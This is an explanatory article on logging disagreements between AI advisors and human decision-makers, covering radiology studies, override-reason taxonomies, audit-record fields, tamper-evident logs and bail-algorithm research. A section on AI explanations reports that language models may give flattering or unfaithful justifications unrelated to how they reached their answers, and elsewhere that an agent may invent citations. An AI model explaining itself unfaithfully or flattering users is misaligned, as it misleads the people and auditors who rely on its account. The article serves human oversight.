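# Recording and Showing Disagreement Between AI Advisors and Human Decision-Makers

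## What counts as a disagreement between an AI advisor and a person?

An AI advisor is a system that recommends or warns while a person keeps the final decision. Hospitals use such systems to mark suspicious areas on scans and suggest treatments, and businesses use them to forecast demand and set prices. When the person and the system reach different answers, much of the software in use stores only the person's. A disagreement record stores what the AI advised, what the person decided, and the circumstances in which they differed. Most research on these records comes from medicine, with some from business and intelligence analysis.

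Suppose a family doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a cough. AI software marks a shadow as abnormal, but the radiologist files a normal report. Some months later, another doctor diagnoses lung cancer. If the hospital kept only the radiologist's report, anyone reviewing the case finds a normal report followed by a late cancer diagnosis. They cannot tell whether the software also missed the tumour, the radiologist saw the software's mark and dismissed it, or the radiologist never saw the mark, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

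*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that had both the AI output and the radiology report on record. The trial ran one AI product on 93,326 chest X-rays in five English hospital trusts, and 558 patients had lung cancer. For 450 of them, both the AI output and the report were abnormal, and the median time to diagnosis was 38 days. For 53, the report was normal but the AI had flagged something, and the median was 106 days. For another 33, both were normal. With only the reports, the last two groups would have been a single group of 86 patients with normal reports.

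These results don't prove that the radiologists were wrong 53 times. The investigators had not planned the comparison in advance, they counted any finding as "abnormal", and they knew of only a few definite errors by the people who wrote the reports. Expert reviewers also found nothing to act on in 21,511 of the 26,505 disagreements they examined. Most disagreements of this sort are noise, which is partly why hospitals don't keep records of them.

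In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) treat a disagreement as any situation in which the AI's output differs from the clinician's preferred course of action. They add that the word does not imply that the AI is an agent with beliefs. Radiologists tend to write "discordance", and the term used at a February 2026 meeting at Columbia University's Data Science Institute (2026) was "human–AI dissonance". A recommendation is an output that the person could act on, such as a flag, a diagnosis or a dose. An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation, made after the person has seen it. Adherence is the share of recommendations that people follow.

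### Overrides, compromises, unread advice and giving way

Disagreement and override can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. The simplest case is an open override, in which the clinician sees the advice, decides otherwise, and perhaps says so. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, a trade-press report from the European Congress of Radiology, describes a pilot project to let radiologists reject an AI finding from within their image archive. Clicking to reject a finding leaves an unambiguous record of the override.

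Partial acceptance of an AI's advice is hard to classify as agreement or disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small clot in a lung artery and a history of bleeding. An AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs. After seeing the recommendation, she might settle on a short course of blood thinners. A yes-or-no field would probably record this as an override because she did not give the full dose. Pozzi and colleagues argue that she did not overrule PE-TER, because without its advice she would have given no drug.

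A person's decision can differ from an AI's advice even if the person never read the advice. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared an AI tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans and found at least one difference in 546 of them (84%). All the radiologists had access to the AI's results when they wrote their reports. An experienced colleague who reviewed the discrepancies sided with the original report in all but two. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues infer from the low agreement that many radiologists probably did not rely on the output at all. The files don't show whether a radiologist weighed the AI's measurement and rejected it or never looked at it, so the 84% can't be read as the rate at which radiologists overrode the tool.

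A disagreement is hardest to see when the person gives way to the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear specialists and trainees to diagnose 100 images unaided, and again three months later with an AI's predictions on screen. The unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 cases, and in 395 of those the second diagnosis matched the AI's. A database that held only the AI's output and the final diagnosis would count all 395 as agreement. It would also need the unaided diagnosis to show that the person and the AI had differed.

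Not all of the 395 were cases of people deferring to the AI. Over the same three months, 33 readings went from right to wrong even though the AI had agreed with the right answer, so people also change their readings when the AI doesn't disagree. Still, people have an obvious reason to defer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the endocrinologist has to document and justify the decision not to take a biopsy, and risks blame if the tool proves right.

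A decision that truly matches the AI's advice can come about in more than one way. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) separates "confirmation", where the clinician already had a plan and the AI's output fitted it, from "acceptance", where the clinician had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. Neither involves a disagreement, but in acceptance nobody had checked the AI's output against an independent judgement.

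### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Whether an override was a good idea depends on whether the advice was good. The table below has four cells, for good and bad advice that was either followed or overridden. The counts come from the 499 readings in which the clinicians in Yi and colleagues' study at first differed from the AI.

| | Person followed the advice | Person overrode the advice |
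|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | Useful correction (379) | Good advice wasted (55 to 71) |
| **Advice was wrong** | Error let through (16) | Error rejected (33 to 49) |

The right-hand column has ranges because the clinicians chose among three diagnoses, so a clinician could reject a wrong AI answer and still choose another wrong one. The AI misread five of the 100 images, so the 13 readers received 65 wrong recommendations in total, and that maximum sets the limits of the ranges.

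Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, produces entries in the lower left cell. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, produces entries in the upper right. A single entry in either cell is weak evidence of either tendency, because the person might have made the same mistake without the advice.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by including readers who get no advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), the experimenters rigged an AI to report "abnormal" on eight chest X-rays that showed no disease. Radiologists without the AI wrongly called these cases positive 51.4% of the time. With the AI's wrong result on screen, the rate rose to between 80.5% and 86.0%, depending on the condition. The effect is large, but the margins of error are wide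 because there were only eight images. The 51.4% error rate without the AI also means that more than half of the errors in the "followed wrong advice" cell would have happened anyway.

How often people follow bad advice also varies with what they are looking at. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers of mammograms corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on coarse, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

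Harm from unjustified overriding is less well recorded. Pozzi and colleagues note a lack of documented cases involving medical AI, so their example is a 2015 rollercoaster accident at the Alton Towers theme park, where staff overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. Such cases may be rare in medicine, but a hospital that discards rejected advice has no way to find them.

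The table also shows why a low override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. Suppose also that overriding a wrong recommendation always leads to a correct decision, and overriding a right one always leads to an incorrect decision. Doctor A overrides only the 50 wrong recommendations and makes 1,000 correct decisions. Doctor B overrides 50 at random, which corrects two or three errors but introduces 47 or 48 new ones, and makes about 905 correct decisions. Both have 95% adherence. Doctor C clicks "accept" without reading, has 100% adherence, and makes 950 correct decisions, which is better than B and worse than A. An administrator who had only the override rates could not rank the three doctors.

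Two other fractions would be more informative than the overall acceptance rate: the share of wrong advice that people follow, and the share of right advice that they override. In the ear-image data, the first is between a quarter and a third, and the second is between 13% and 16%. The clinicians could therefore tell right advice from wrong, though imperfectly, which the overall acceptance rate of 79% does not show. Computing either fraction requires knowing which advice was right, and that is itself difficult to establish.

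### Why keep a record at all

People who recommend disagreement records have at least three purposes in mind, and a record that serves one may be useless for another.

Oversight means finding faults in the AI or in how people use it. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), an expert panel of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advises hospital departments to track how often the AI and the staff disagree and to assess the clinical impact. For oversight, the pattern of disagreement matters more than any single case. Carey quotes the radiologist Hugh Harvey as saying that if a whole department consistently disagrees with the AI, the AI has a problem, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may lie with that radiologist. This is a reasonable first screen, but that radiologist could also be the only one reading the output carefully.

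Accountability means establishing who decided what and why, so the record of each case has to include the reason as well as the decision. Patients seem to want such records. In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance* (2025), a survey about AI in prostate cancer diagnosis, every patient who responded thought the laboratory should keep a record of the AI's output. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2025), 201 of 222 patients wanted a full explanation whenever the doctor's reading differed from the AI's. These are stated preferences, and they don't show whether the explanations would improve care.

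Learning means that people or the AI make better decisions later. The Royal College's panel suggests reviewing the AI's error patterns, using them in staff training and discussing them at departmental learning meetings. To do that, someone has to go back and find out what was actually wrong with the patient.

The purposes can also conflict. Some of the radiologists in Carey's account worried that a logged disagreement could count against them. People with that worry may stop logging disagreements, which also spoils the data for oversight and learning.

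### What the clinician should do next

Bioethicists have mostly asked how a clinician should respond when the AI disagrees. Pozzi and colleagues sort the existing answers into deferring to the AI, overruling it, and asking another human, and each response would need a different record.

The case for deferring rests on accuracy. As Pozzi and colleagues report, the philosophers Bjerring and Busch hold that a doctor facing a superior system ought, as a matter of knowledge, to align with its verdict, though they worry about what this does to patient-centred medicine. Trained intuition may excuse departing from the verdict, but the doctor has to justify doing so. Grote and Berens argue more mildly that if a dermatologist and an algorithm are equally confident, deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable, since it probably learned from several experts' opinions. Pozzi and colleagues reply that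 claims of superhuman accuracy are often inflated and that the two sides have different evidence. Dr Parker, for example, can see that her patient is stable and hear that the patient fears another bleed.

A hospital with a policy of deferring to the AI would need a justification for each exception. For at least a sample of cases, it would also need clinicians' own readings, made before they see the AI's. Without those readings, the log would show mostly agreement because clinicians were following the AI, and nobody could check whether the AI is the better judge.

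Most official guidance supports holding to one's own view. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules grant this power without guidance on when to use it, which leaves room for algorithm aversion. To support this position, the record needs to include the override and the reason for it, especially any evidence the clinician had that the AI lacked.

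*Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) gives the third answer. Under its "rule of disagreement", a physician may proceed if the AI confirms their diagnosis, and consults another physician if the AI contradicts it. The rule works only if the physician commits to a diagnosis first. Kempt and Nagel warn that doctors may fit their diagnosis to the AI's answer, and they suggest software that responds only after the physician has given a diagnosis. The record would therefore need a time-stamped first diagnosis, the AI's output and the other physician's opinion.

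Applying the rule to every difference would add a lot of work. In the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, the AI and the report differed on 30% of X-rays, and a hospital would have to send all of these to another reader, usually to no purpose. Pozzi and colleagues add that a patient with a clot in the lung may not have time to wait, and that the other physician may propose yet another treatment.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) raise another objection to the rule that disagreement calls for another physician. They argue that agreement needs a justification too, because a doctor and an AI can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. The X-ray trial partly supports this: the longest median delay, 177 days, was among the 33 cancer patients whose AI result and report were both normal. If agreement also called for another physician,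 the AI would save no time, which Jongsma and Sand count as a reason to reject the rule. Recording agreements takes less work than having another physician review them, and the hospital should do it because a log of disagreements alone leaves out the shared errors.

Pozzi and colleagues do not want a standard protocol for every disagreement. Disputes may be about the evidence, how much weight it deserves, or what the patient values. PE-TER and Dr Parker may both be being cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. A record that fits this view would include the clinician's first plan, the AI's recommendation, her final plan, and a note of what they disagreed about. This would take a busy doctor much more work than clicking "reject". Because the case is hypothetical, it offers no evidence on whether doctors would fill in such a note reliably.

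## What must be recorded so that a disagreement can be checked later?

The person who checks a disagreement is usually not the person who made the decision, and may check it months later. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear, people who look for faults across many cases, and people who enforce rules and contracts. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while safety officers watch for a gradual loss of accuracy. The record therefore needs to give the radiologist the details of a single case, in a consistent format so that the safety officers can compare thousands of cases.

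A record with nine fields would let someone check a disagreement later: the inputs available at the time, the model version, the advice, its stated confidence, whether and when the software displayed it, the person's view beforehand, the final action, the reason for any override, and the outcome. These fields come from several proposals, most of them untested.

### What each field is for

The record should include a saved copy of the inputs the AI used, because a patient's chart changes as test results arrive and staff correct errors. A reviewer who opens today's chart can't tell whether the AI or the doctor had a given result at the time of the decision. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a demonstration record from equipment maintenance, where an AI proposes a label for a fault and a human steward checks it. The record links to a snapshot of the evidence and lists the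 steward's actions in order. The steward rejected one argument because it did not apply to that serial number, added a note that replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault, and approved the label "damper linkage failure". The score for a sensor fault fell from 0.91 to −1.02 while the score for a linkage fault stayed at 0.84, so a later reader can see why the leading explanation changed.

The record must also include the model version and the alert threshold, because suppliers update their models and hospitals change their thresholds. Without both, nobody can rerun the case or tell whether an update has already removed the fault. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking AI systems against the EU's AI Act, counts logs with no link to the system version as a gap. *Guarded Commits* (2026), a design for human approvals in workflows that use language models, also stores the version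 of the policy that determined whether a person had to review an output.

The log should record the advice exactly as the person saw it. Otherwise a reviewer can't tell bad advice from good advice that the software worded badly. The log should also record the AI's stated confidence, so that a reviewer can see whether a doctor overrode a near-certain warning or one with confidence close to 50%. Without it, nobody can check the AI's calibration, such as whether its "90% sure" statements are right nine times in ten.

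Recording when advice was displayed helps reviewers distinguish an override from a case where the advice was never displayed. The chest-scan files in Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues' study did not allow this distinction. However, a display time does not show whether anyone read the advice.

The record must include the person's view from before they saw the advice, or a reviewer can't tell whether they agreed with it or gave in to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that an accountant write down an independent estimate before seeing the language model's output, with its sources and a statement of uncertainty. The accountant then rates agreement from 1 to 7, notes any evidence that only one side used, says where the reasoning diverges, and signs a conclusion. The paper acknowledges that the record doesn't establish that its entries are truthful. A difference between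 the first and last estimates shows that the accountant revised the estimate, but the revision could have made it worse.

Many comparisons lack this field. *Assess AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) sets out the data that hospitals send to Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry for monitoring AI tools. The registry accepts only reports with "final" status. Comparing a final report with the AI's result can show that they differ, but not whether the AI changed the radiologist's mind.

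The record has to state what the person finally did. A status such as "overridden" doesn't show whether they did the opposite of the advice, did something milder, or followed it an hour later.

Recording the reason for an override matters because an override does not always mean disagreement. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a plant operator who ignores a warning that a pump is about to fail. She may have a spare ready and want to find out whether the prediction is right. Without her reason, a reviewer would probably assume she distrusted the AI or missed the warning.

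The record needs a case number that matches the organisation's other systems, so that reviewers can link it to what later happened. Without that link, a hospital can count its disagreements but can't find out how the cases turned out.

### One case, recorded fully and thinly

Suppose a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. An AI advisor recommends admitting her, and the doctor sends her home. Three days later she returns, much sicker. The table compares an invented complete record with a log that keeps little more than the alert and a status.

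| Field | Complete record | Thin log |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Oxygen level 91% at 13:20; blood culture pending | Today's chart, which now includes a positive blood culture |
| Model version | Version 4.2; recommends admission above 10% risk | Missing |
| Advice | Admit | Admit |
| Stated confidence | 14% risk of serious decline within a week | Missing |
| Display | On the doctor's screen at 14:10 | "Alert generated", 14:10 |
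| View before advice | Send home with antibiotics, entered at 14:05 | Missing |
| Final action | Sent home at 14:40 with antibiotics; phone call booked for next morning | "Overridden" |
| Override reason | "Oxygen 96% on repeat. Hands were cold the first time." | "Other" |
| Outcome | Returned on day 3 and admitted | In another system, with no link |

A reviewer reading only the thin log would probably conclude that the doctor ignored a warning about a patient with a bloodstream infection. The complete record shows that neither the doctor nor the AI had the culture result, and that the doctor had a newer oxygen reading that the AI lacked.

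The reviewer can also rerun version 4.2 with 96% in place of 91%. If the estimated risk falls below 10%, the alert came from a bad measurement, and the remedy might be a quicker way to enter repeat readings. If the risk stays above 10%, something other than the oxygen level triggered the alert, and the doctor's reason did not address it. Neither result shows whether sending her home was a mistake, since some low-risk patients get worse anyway.

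### More than accept or reject

The doctor in this example booked a phone call that was not part of the original plan, which a yes-or-no field could not record. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) distinguish three responses. A clinician can accept the recommendation as it stands, modify it by doing something different but related, or reject it for an alternative that may be unrelated. Each record has the form (s, r, δ, a, k, c, o): the patient's state, the recommendation, the response, the action taken, the clinician, the payment contract, and an outcome observed later, such as blood pressure after 30 days.

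Singh and colleagues consider "modify" the most informative response. If the AI recommends 10 mg of a drug and the clinician gives 5 mg, the record shows that the recommendation was roughly right but that the clinician preferred a lower dose. However, the boundary between "modify" and "reject" is unclear. Sending the pneumonia patient home with a phone call could count as a mild form of observation or as a refusal to observe her.

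The framework also sorts overrides by cause. The clinician may have information that the AI doesn't, judge the same facts differently, lack time, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry out the advice. Singh and colleagues illustrate lack of skill with three clinicians who receive the same recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the blood tests and accepts. A newly trained nurse practitioner has never started the drug alone, so he refers the patient to a specialist. Another junior clinician accepts it, as she does 95% of recommendations. A tally would show two in favour and one against, although only the experienced doctor had properly weighed the advice.

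Clinicians don't label their overrides as caused by a lack of skill, so the software would have to infer the cause from patterns of behaviour. The idea came from work in a live clinical deployment, but Singh and colleagues were still testing its predictions when they published it.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a shared format for records of people and AI agents working together. When a person edits an AI's draft, the record includes the original, the exact changes, the edited version, the reviewer, the reason and the time. The reviewer can also set a flag called "intent_preserved" to true if they reworded the same decision, or to false if they replaced it with a different one. Frequent rewording suggests that the AI makes good decisions but writes badly, while frequent replacement suggests that its decisions are poor.

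An example from Shahid and colleagues shows how hard the flag is to apply. A reviewer edits a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged, making the tone warmer and adding that the writer has requested a goodwill credit. The record marks the intent as preserved, although requesting a credit looks like a new decision. Users of CHAP decide what the flag means, so two reviewers could label the same edit differently. The protocol is a public draft. Two separate software versions pass the same technical tests, which shows that programs can exchange the records but not that people fill them in consistently.

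Radiology has a more specialised format, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)*, which is meant to let systems pass assessments of AI findings to each other. Participants from nine organisations identified this need at a test event in Trieste in 2024, according to Kammerer (2025). IHE, a body that specifies how medical systems exchange data, released AIRA for trial implementation in June 2025, so suppliers can build and test it.

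### A common list of reasons

One hospital's menu of override reasons may list "Inaccurate allergy" and another's "Allergy is erroneous", and an analyst has to work out that they mean the same thing. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded work on a standard list. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, drew on 30 articles and 150 reasons supplied by six health systems and software companies. The team sorted the reasons into draft categories and revised the categories after two rounds of interviews.

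Existing menus gave little detail about why patients declined advice. "Patient refused" could mean that the patient feared side effects, couldn't afford the treatment or had no transport, and each would need a different response. Boxwala and colleagues therefore added more specific patient reasons, using research on why people don't follow medical advice.

The categories were too abstract for a busy screen, so *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025) gives short versions. The list has six domains and 28 subdomains.

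| Why the person declined | Examples of wording on screen |
|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to this patient | "Already performed"; "Previously tolerated" |
| It came at the wrong time or to the wrong person | "Not enough time"; "Not my role" |
| The evidence is in doubt | "Outdated evidence"; "Specialist recommendation" |
| The effect on health is a concern | "Risks outweigh benefits"; "Contraindication" |
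| It conflicts with the patient's wishes or values | "Patient prefers alternative"; "Religious beliefs" |
| It is not practical | "Too expensive for patient"; "Unavailable locally" |

Four interviewees reviewed the wording and wanted phrases that were short, specific and unambiguous. They also noted that patients can increasingly read their own notes, so a reason written for colleagues shouldn't insult the patient. A few suspected that staff would choose reasons more carefully if they expected someone to act on them, and might just pick the first option if their answers seemed to vanish into a "black box". This was speculation, as the interviewers did not measure how staff behave.

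Standard codes also lose detail. Under the format that Boxwala and colleagues favour, the doctor could see "Contraindication: Gastrointestinal bleeding", but the analyst would receive only the general contraindication code. A link to the relevant entry in the patient's chart would keep the detail, but would mean more work for software developers and for the person overriding. No hospital had piloted the list when the 2025 report came out, so the evidence for it consists of interviews and sorting exercises.

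### When no advice appears

In shadow mode, software logs its advice without showing it to the decision-maker. The person's decision is therefore an independent judgement, which is hard to obtain once the AI is in normal use. The log can't show how people would have responded to the advice. Every entry needs a "shadow" label so that analysts don't count differences as overrides, and CHAP includes such a label. An AI agent starts in shadow mode, moves to a trial in which a person reviews every output, and then enters normal use. Shahid and colleagues suggest agreement and override rates as evidence for each step, but leave the thresholds to the organisation.

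The absence of an alert is harder to interpret in normal use. The software may have crashed, found nothing worth raising, or found something that a threshold or a user's settings blocked, and a log of displayed alerts doesn't record which of these happened.

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) presents SpotMe, a prototype that records some of these silences. SpotMe monitors a person exploring a data dashboard. Every 15 seconds, it uses the last 30 seconds of screen images, speech and mouse activity to decide whether to stay silent, offer help, or help directly. An audit panel lists the help it gave and a selection of the moments when it gave none. Each entry summarises the evidence, the help available, and the case for and against interrupting.

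In one example, rumours about a county lead a user to look at its data. SpotMe's preferred response is to help him interpret the data more cautiously, but he has turned off help with interpretation. The log records both the preferred response and the one his settings allowed, so a reviewer can tell whether the settings blocked a warning or SpotMe failed to identify the need for one.

Khan and colleagues tried SpotMe with 16 people, in single sessions of about 90 minutes. Before opening the panel, some participants had mistaken silence for a delay. Afterwards, all 16 gave at least 5 out of 7 to a statement that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe made its choices. Five disagreed with a decision or with part of its explanation. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and the study can't show that the panel would improve decisions at work. Disagreeing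 with an entry didn't change what SpotMe did next. One participant wanted to tell it not to stay silent next time, but the prototype had no control for this.

An override log can look better as an AI gets worse. Singh and colleagues warn that if a system learns from overrides to stop making a recommendation, nobody can override it any more, so the override rate falls. The log doesn't show the patients who needed the advice. They recommend keeping track of what a system has stopped recommending.

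### What an AI's own explanation can show

SpotMe's panel gives the user an account of the evidence and justification for each choice. Khan and colleagues say this account is not a trace of the model's reasoning. The same caution applies whenever a language model explains its own advice, because the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the advice. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it matches what led to the answer.

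The review *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that asking a model to explain itself is not enough to get a faithful explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons. Models probably lack real insight into their own workings, and a request for an explanation can change the answer. A model may also write a coherent justification for a wrong answer, for example because it tends to tell users what they want to hear.

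An AI advisor's explanation can be untrustworthy even when its answer is correct. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested clinical language models on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than wrong ones. An auditor who checks only whether the advice was right could approve a model whose stated reasons had little to do with its answers.

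A model's explanations of its own behavior contain some information about how it will behave. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict a model's behavior with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. They are useful clues, though most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to self-written explanations, so it is still uncertain how unfaithful these explanations are.

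The record should keep the AI's rationale, since the person may have relied on it, and label it as AI-written. The record also needs the inputs and the model version. If the AI in the pneumonia case had cited low oxygen as its reason, the reviewer could test that by rerunning the model with the higher reading. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the test would need several runs.

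### Tampering, privacy and staff time

Records matter most when something has gone wrong, which is also when someone may want to change them. CHAP uses a log that people can add to but not edit without leaving a trace, and corrections go in as new entries. Software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and stores it in the next one. If someone later changes the reason in entry 40 from "Other" to "Oxygen 96% on repeat", entry 40 no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 41. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute all the later fingerprints, so CHAP also lets participants sign their entries and lets an outside service hold evidence of the log's contents.

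None of this guarantees that an entry is true. Shahid and colleagues say that CHAP can't defend against a person who approves a draft without reading it or against an AI agent that invents a citation.

Permanent logs create a privacy problem, because a hospital can't easily remove a patient's details from them. Shahid and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive material in a separate encrypted store and putting only a reference and a fingerprint in the log. They admit that their draft doesn't fully solve confidentiality. If the hospital deletes the stored material, the fingerprint stays in the log, but a reviewer can no longer see the inputs. SpotMe's developers cleared its working store of screen images and speech before each new participant. A commercial product that did the same would protect its users' privacy, but an auditor would have only the AI's summary of what it had used.

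Software can fill in all nine fields except the person's view beforehand and the override reason, so only those two need take staff time. Singh and colleagues roughly estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Spending ten seconds documenting each one would take 67 to 100 minutes a week. Boxwala and colleagues suggest not asking for a reason where nobody has a good use for it.

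*ComplianceAtlas* treats logging only a sample of cases as a gap, but the two fields that people fill in need not be recorded for every case. A hospital could log the automatic fields for every case, and ask for the first view and the reason only in a random sample and in cases where a mistake would be serious. It would have to choose those cases before the AI's advice appears, because nobody can reconstruct an independent first view afterwards.

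## Can the record show who was right?

A hospital could fill in all nine fields for every case and still not know whether the AI or the person was right. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* describes a telephone line on which software recommended how urgently each caller needed care and an emergency physician then made their own recommendation. Over 15,196 calls, the physician agreed with the software in 56% of cases, chose something less urgent in 34% and something more urgent in 10%. Those rates are equally consistent with good doctors correcting overcautious software and with doctors telling sick people to wait.

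### What the disagreements can settle

Suppose an AI and a person each choose between two answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", and the person decides without seeing the AI's answer. Every case then belongs to one of four groups: both are right (a cases), only the AI is right (b), only the person is right (c), or both are wrong (d). Over N cases, the AI's accuracy is (a + b)/N and the person's is (a + c)/N. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (b − c)/N. The disagreements are the b + c cases, so:

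AI accuracy − human accuracy = disagreement rate × (share of disagreements the AI gets right − share the person gets right)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI is right 900 times, the person is right 850 times, and they disagree 150 times.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 800 | 100 |
| **AI wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The AI is right in 100 of the 150 disagreements and the person is right in 50, so the formula gives 15% × (2/3 − 1/3) = 5%. Experts could work out that the AI was five percentage points more accurate by reviewing those 150 files, without opening the other 850.

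They could not work out how accurate the AI or the person was. If both were right every time they agreed, the AI would score 95% and the person 90%. If both were wrong in 400 of those cases, the scores would be 55% and 50%, but the 150 disputed files would look the same. In the example, both are wrong in 50 cases, and a log of disagreements would include none of them.

Guidance on diagnostic tests from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a small example of this. A new test and an older one gave different results for 9 of 220 people, and a definitive test showed that the new one was right about 8 of the 9. The two tests agreed about the other 211 people but were both wrong about 7 of them. The new test missed seven sick people in all, but someone who checked only the nine disagreements would find just one of them.

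The FDA also warns against a shortcut in which an investigator assumes that all the agreements are right, corrects the older test's result wherever the definitive test contradicts it, and recalculates agreement between the tests. In the example, this raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The correction can never lower agreement, and even a coin flip in place of the definitive test would raise it.

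So reviewers need to check some of the agreements too. In the 1,000-case example, a random sample of 170 of the 850 agreements would contain about ten shared errors. From that, a reviewer could estimate that all 850 contained between 30 and 90, which is imprecise but much better than assuming there were none.

The formula still holds if the person saw the advice first, because it is only arithmetic, but it then compares the AI with someone the AI has already influenced. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, reports on 102,059 virtual doctor's visits in which clinicians chose the AI's top-ranked diagnosis 60.9% of the time. The review counts this as agreement, not accuracy, because the clinicians could see the AI's list.

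### When the decision hides the outcome

In the cases so far, a reviewer could look up the right answer. Often, though, the decision determines whether there is an answer to look up, which is the problem of selective outcomes. In the standard example, bail, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, with advice from an algorithm that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. If the judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice, the court later finds out how that person behaved, but if the judge detains a defendant against its advice, nobody finds out whether release would have been safe.

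Medicine has the same problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that researchers have long called it verification bias. Only some patients get the definitive test, and doctors choose which ones. If a doctor dismisses an AI warning and orders no scan, no result can prove the doctor wrong. A log of dismissed warnings can therefore make doctors look better than they are.

Comparing detained defendants with released ones of the same age and criminal record may not show how the detained ones would have behaved, because the judge may have detained them based on facts that aren't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies such unrecorded information as a further difficulty in judging whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions.

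Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to work around the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Roughly half of all overrides were detentions, so their outcomes could not be checked. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 98%, if all the detained defendants would have behaved well on release, to zero, if all of them would have misbehaved.

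To narrow that range, Angelova and colleagues first compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. Otherwise, a judge who simply preferred to release more people could look like a bad predictor.

They then used the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar people, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would approximate the rate for the whole group. To estimate that rate, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if all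 were released. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm.

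The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and they had similar experience and politics. Their one notable background difference was that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

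These results depend on the extended line being accurate and on the judges caring only about misconduct, as the law required. The first assumption seems fairly safe, because at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm under a more cautious method. The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so a court could use this method to assess its override policy, but not to discipline a particular judge.

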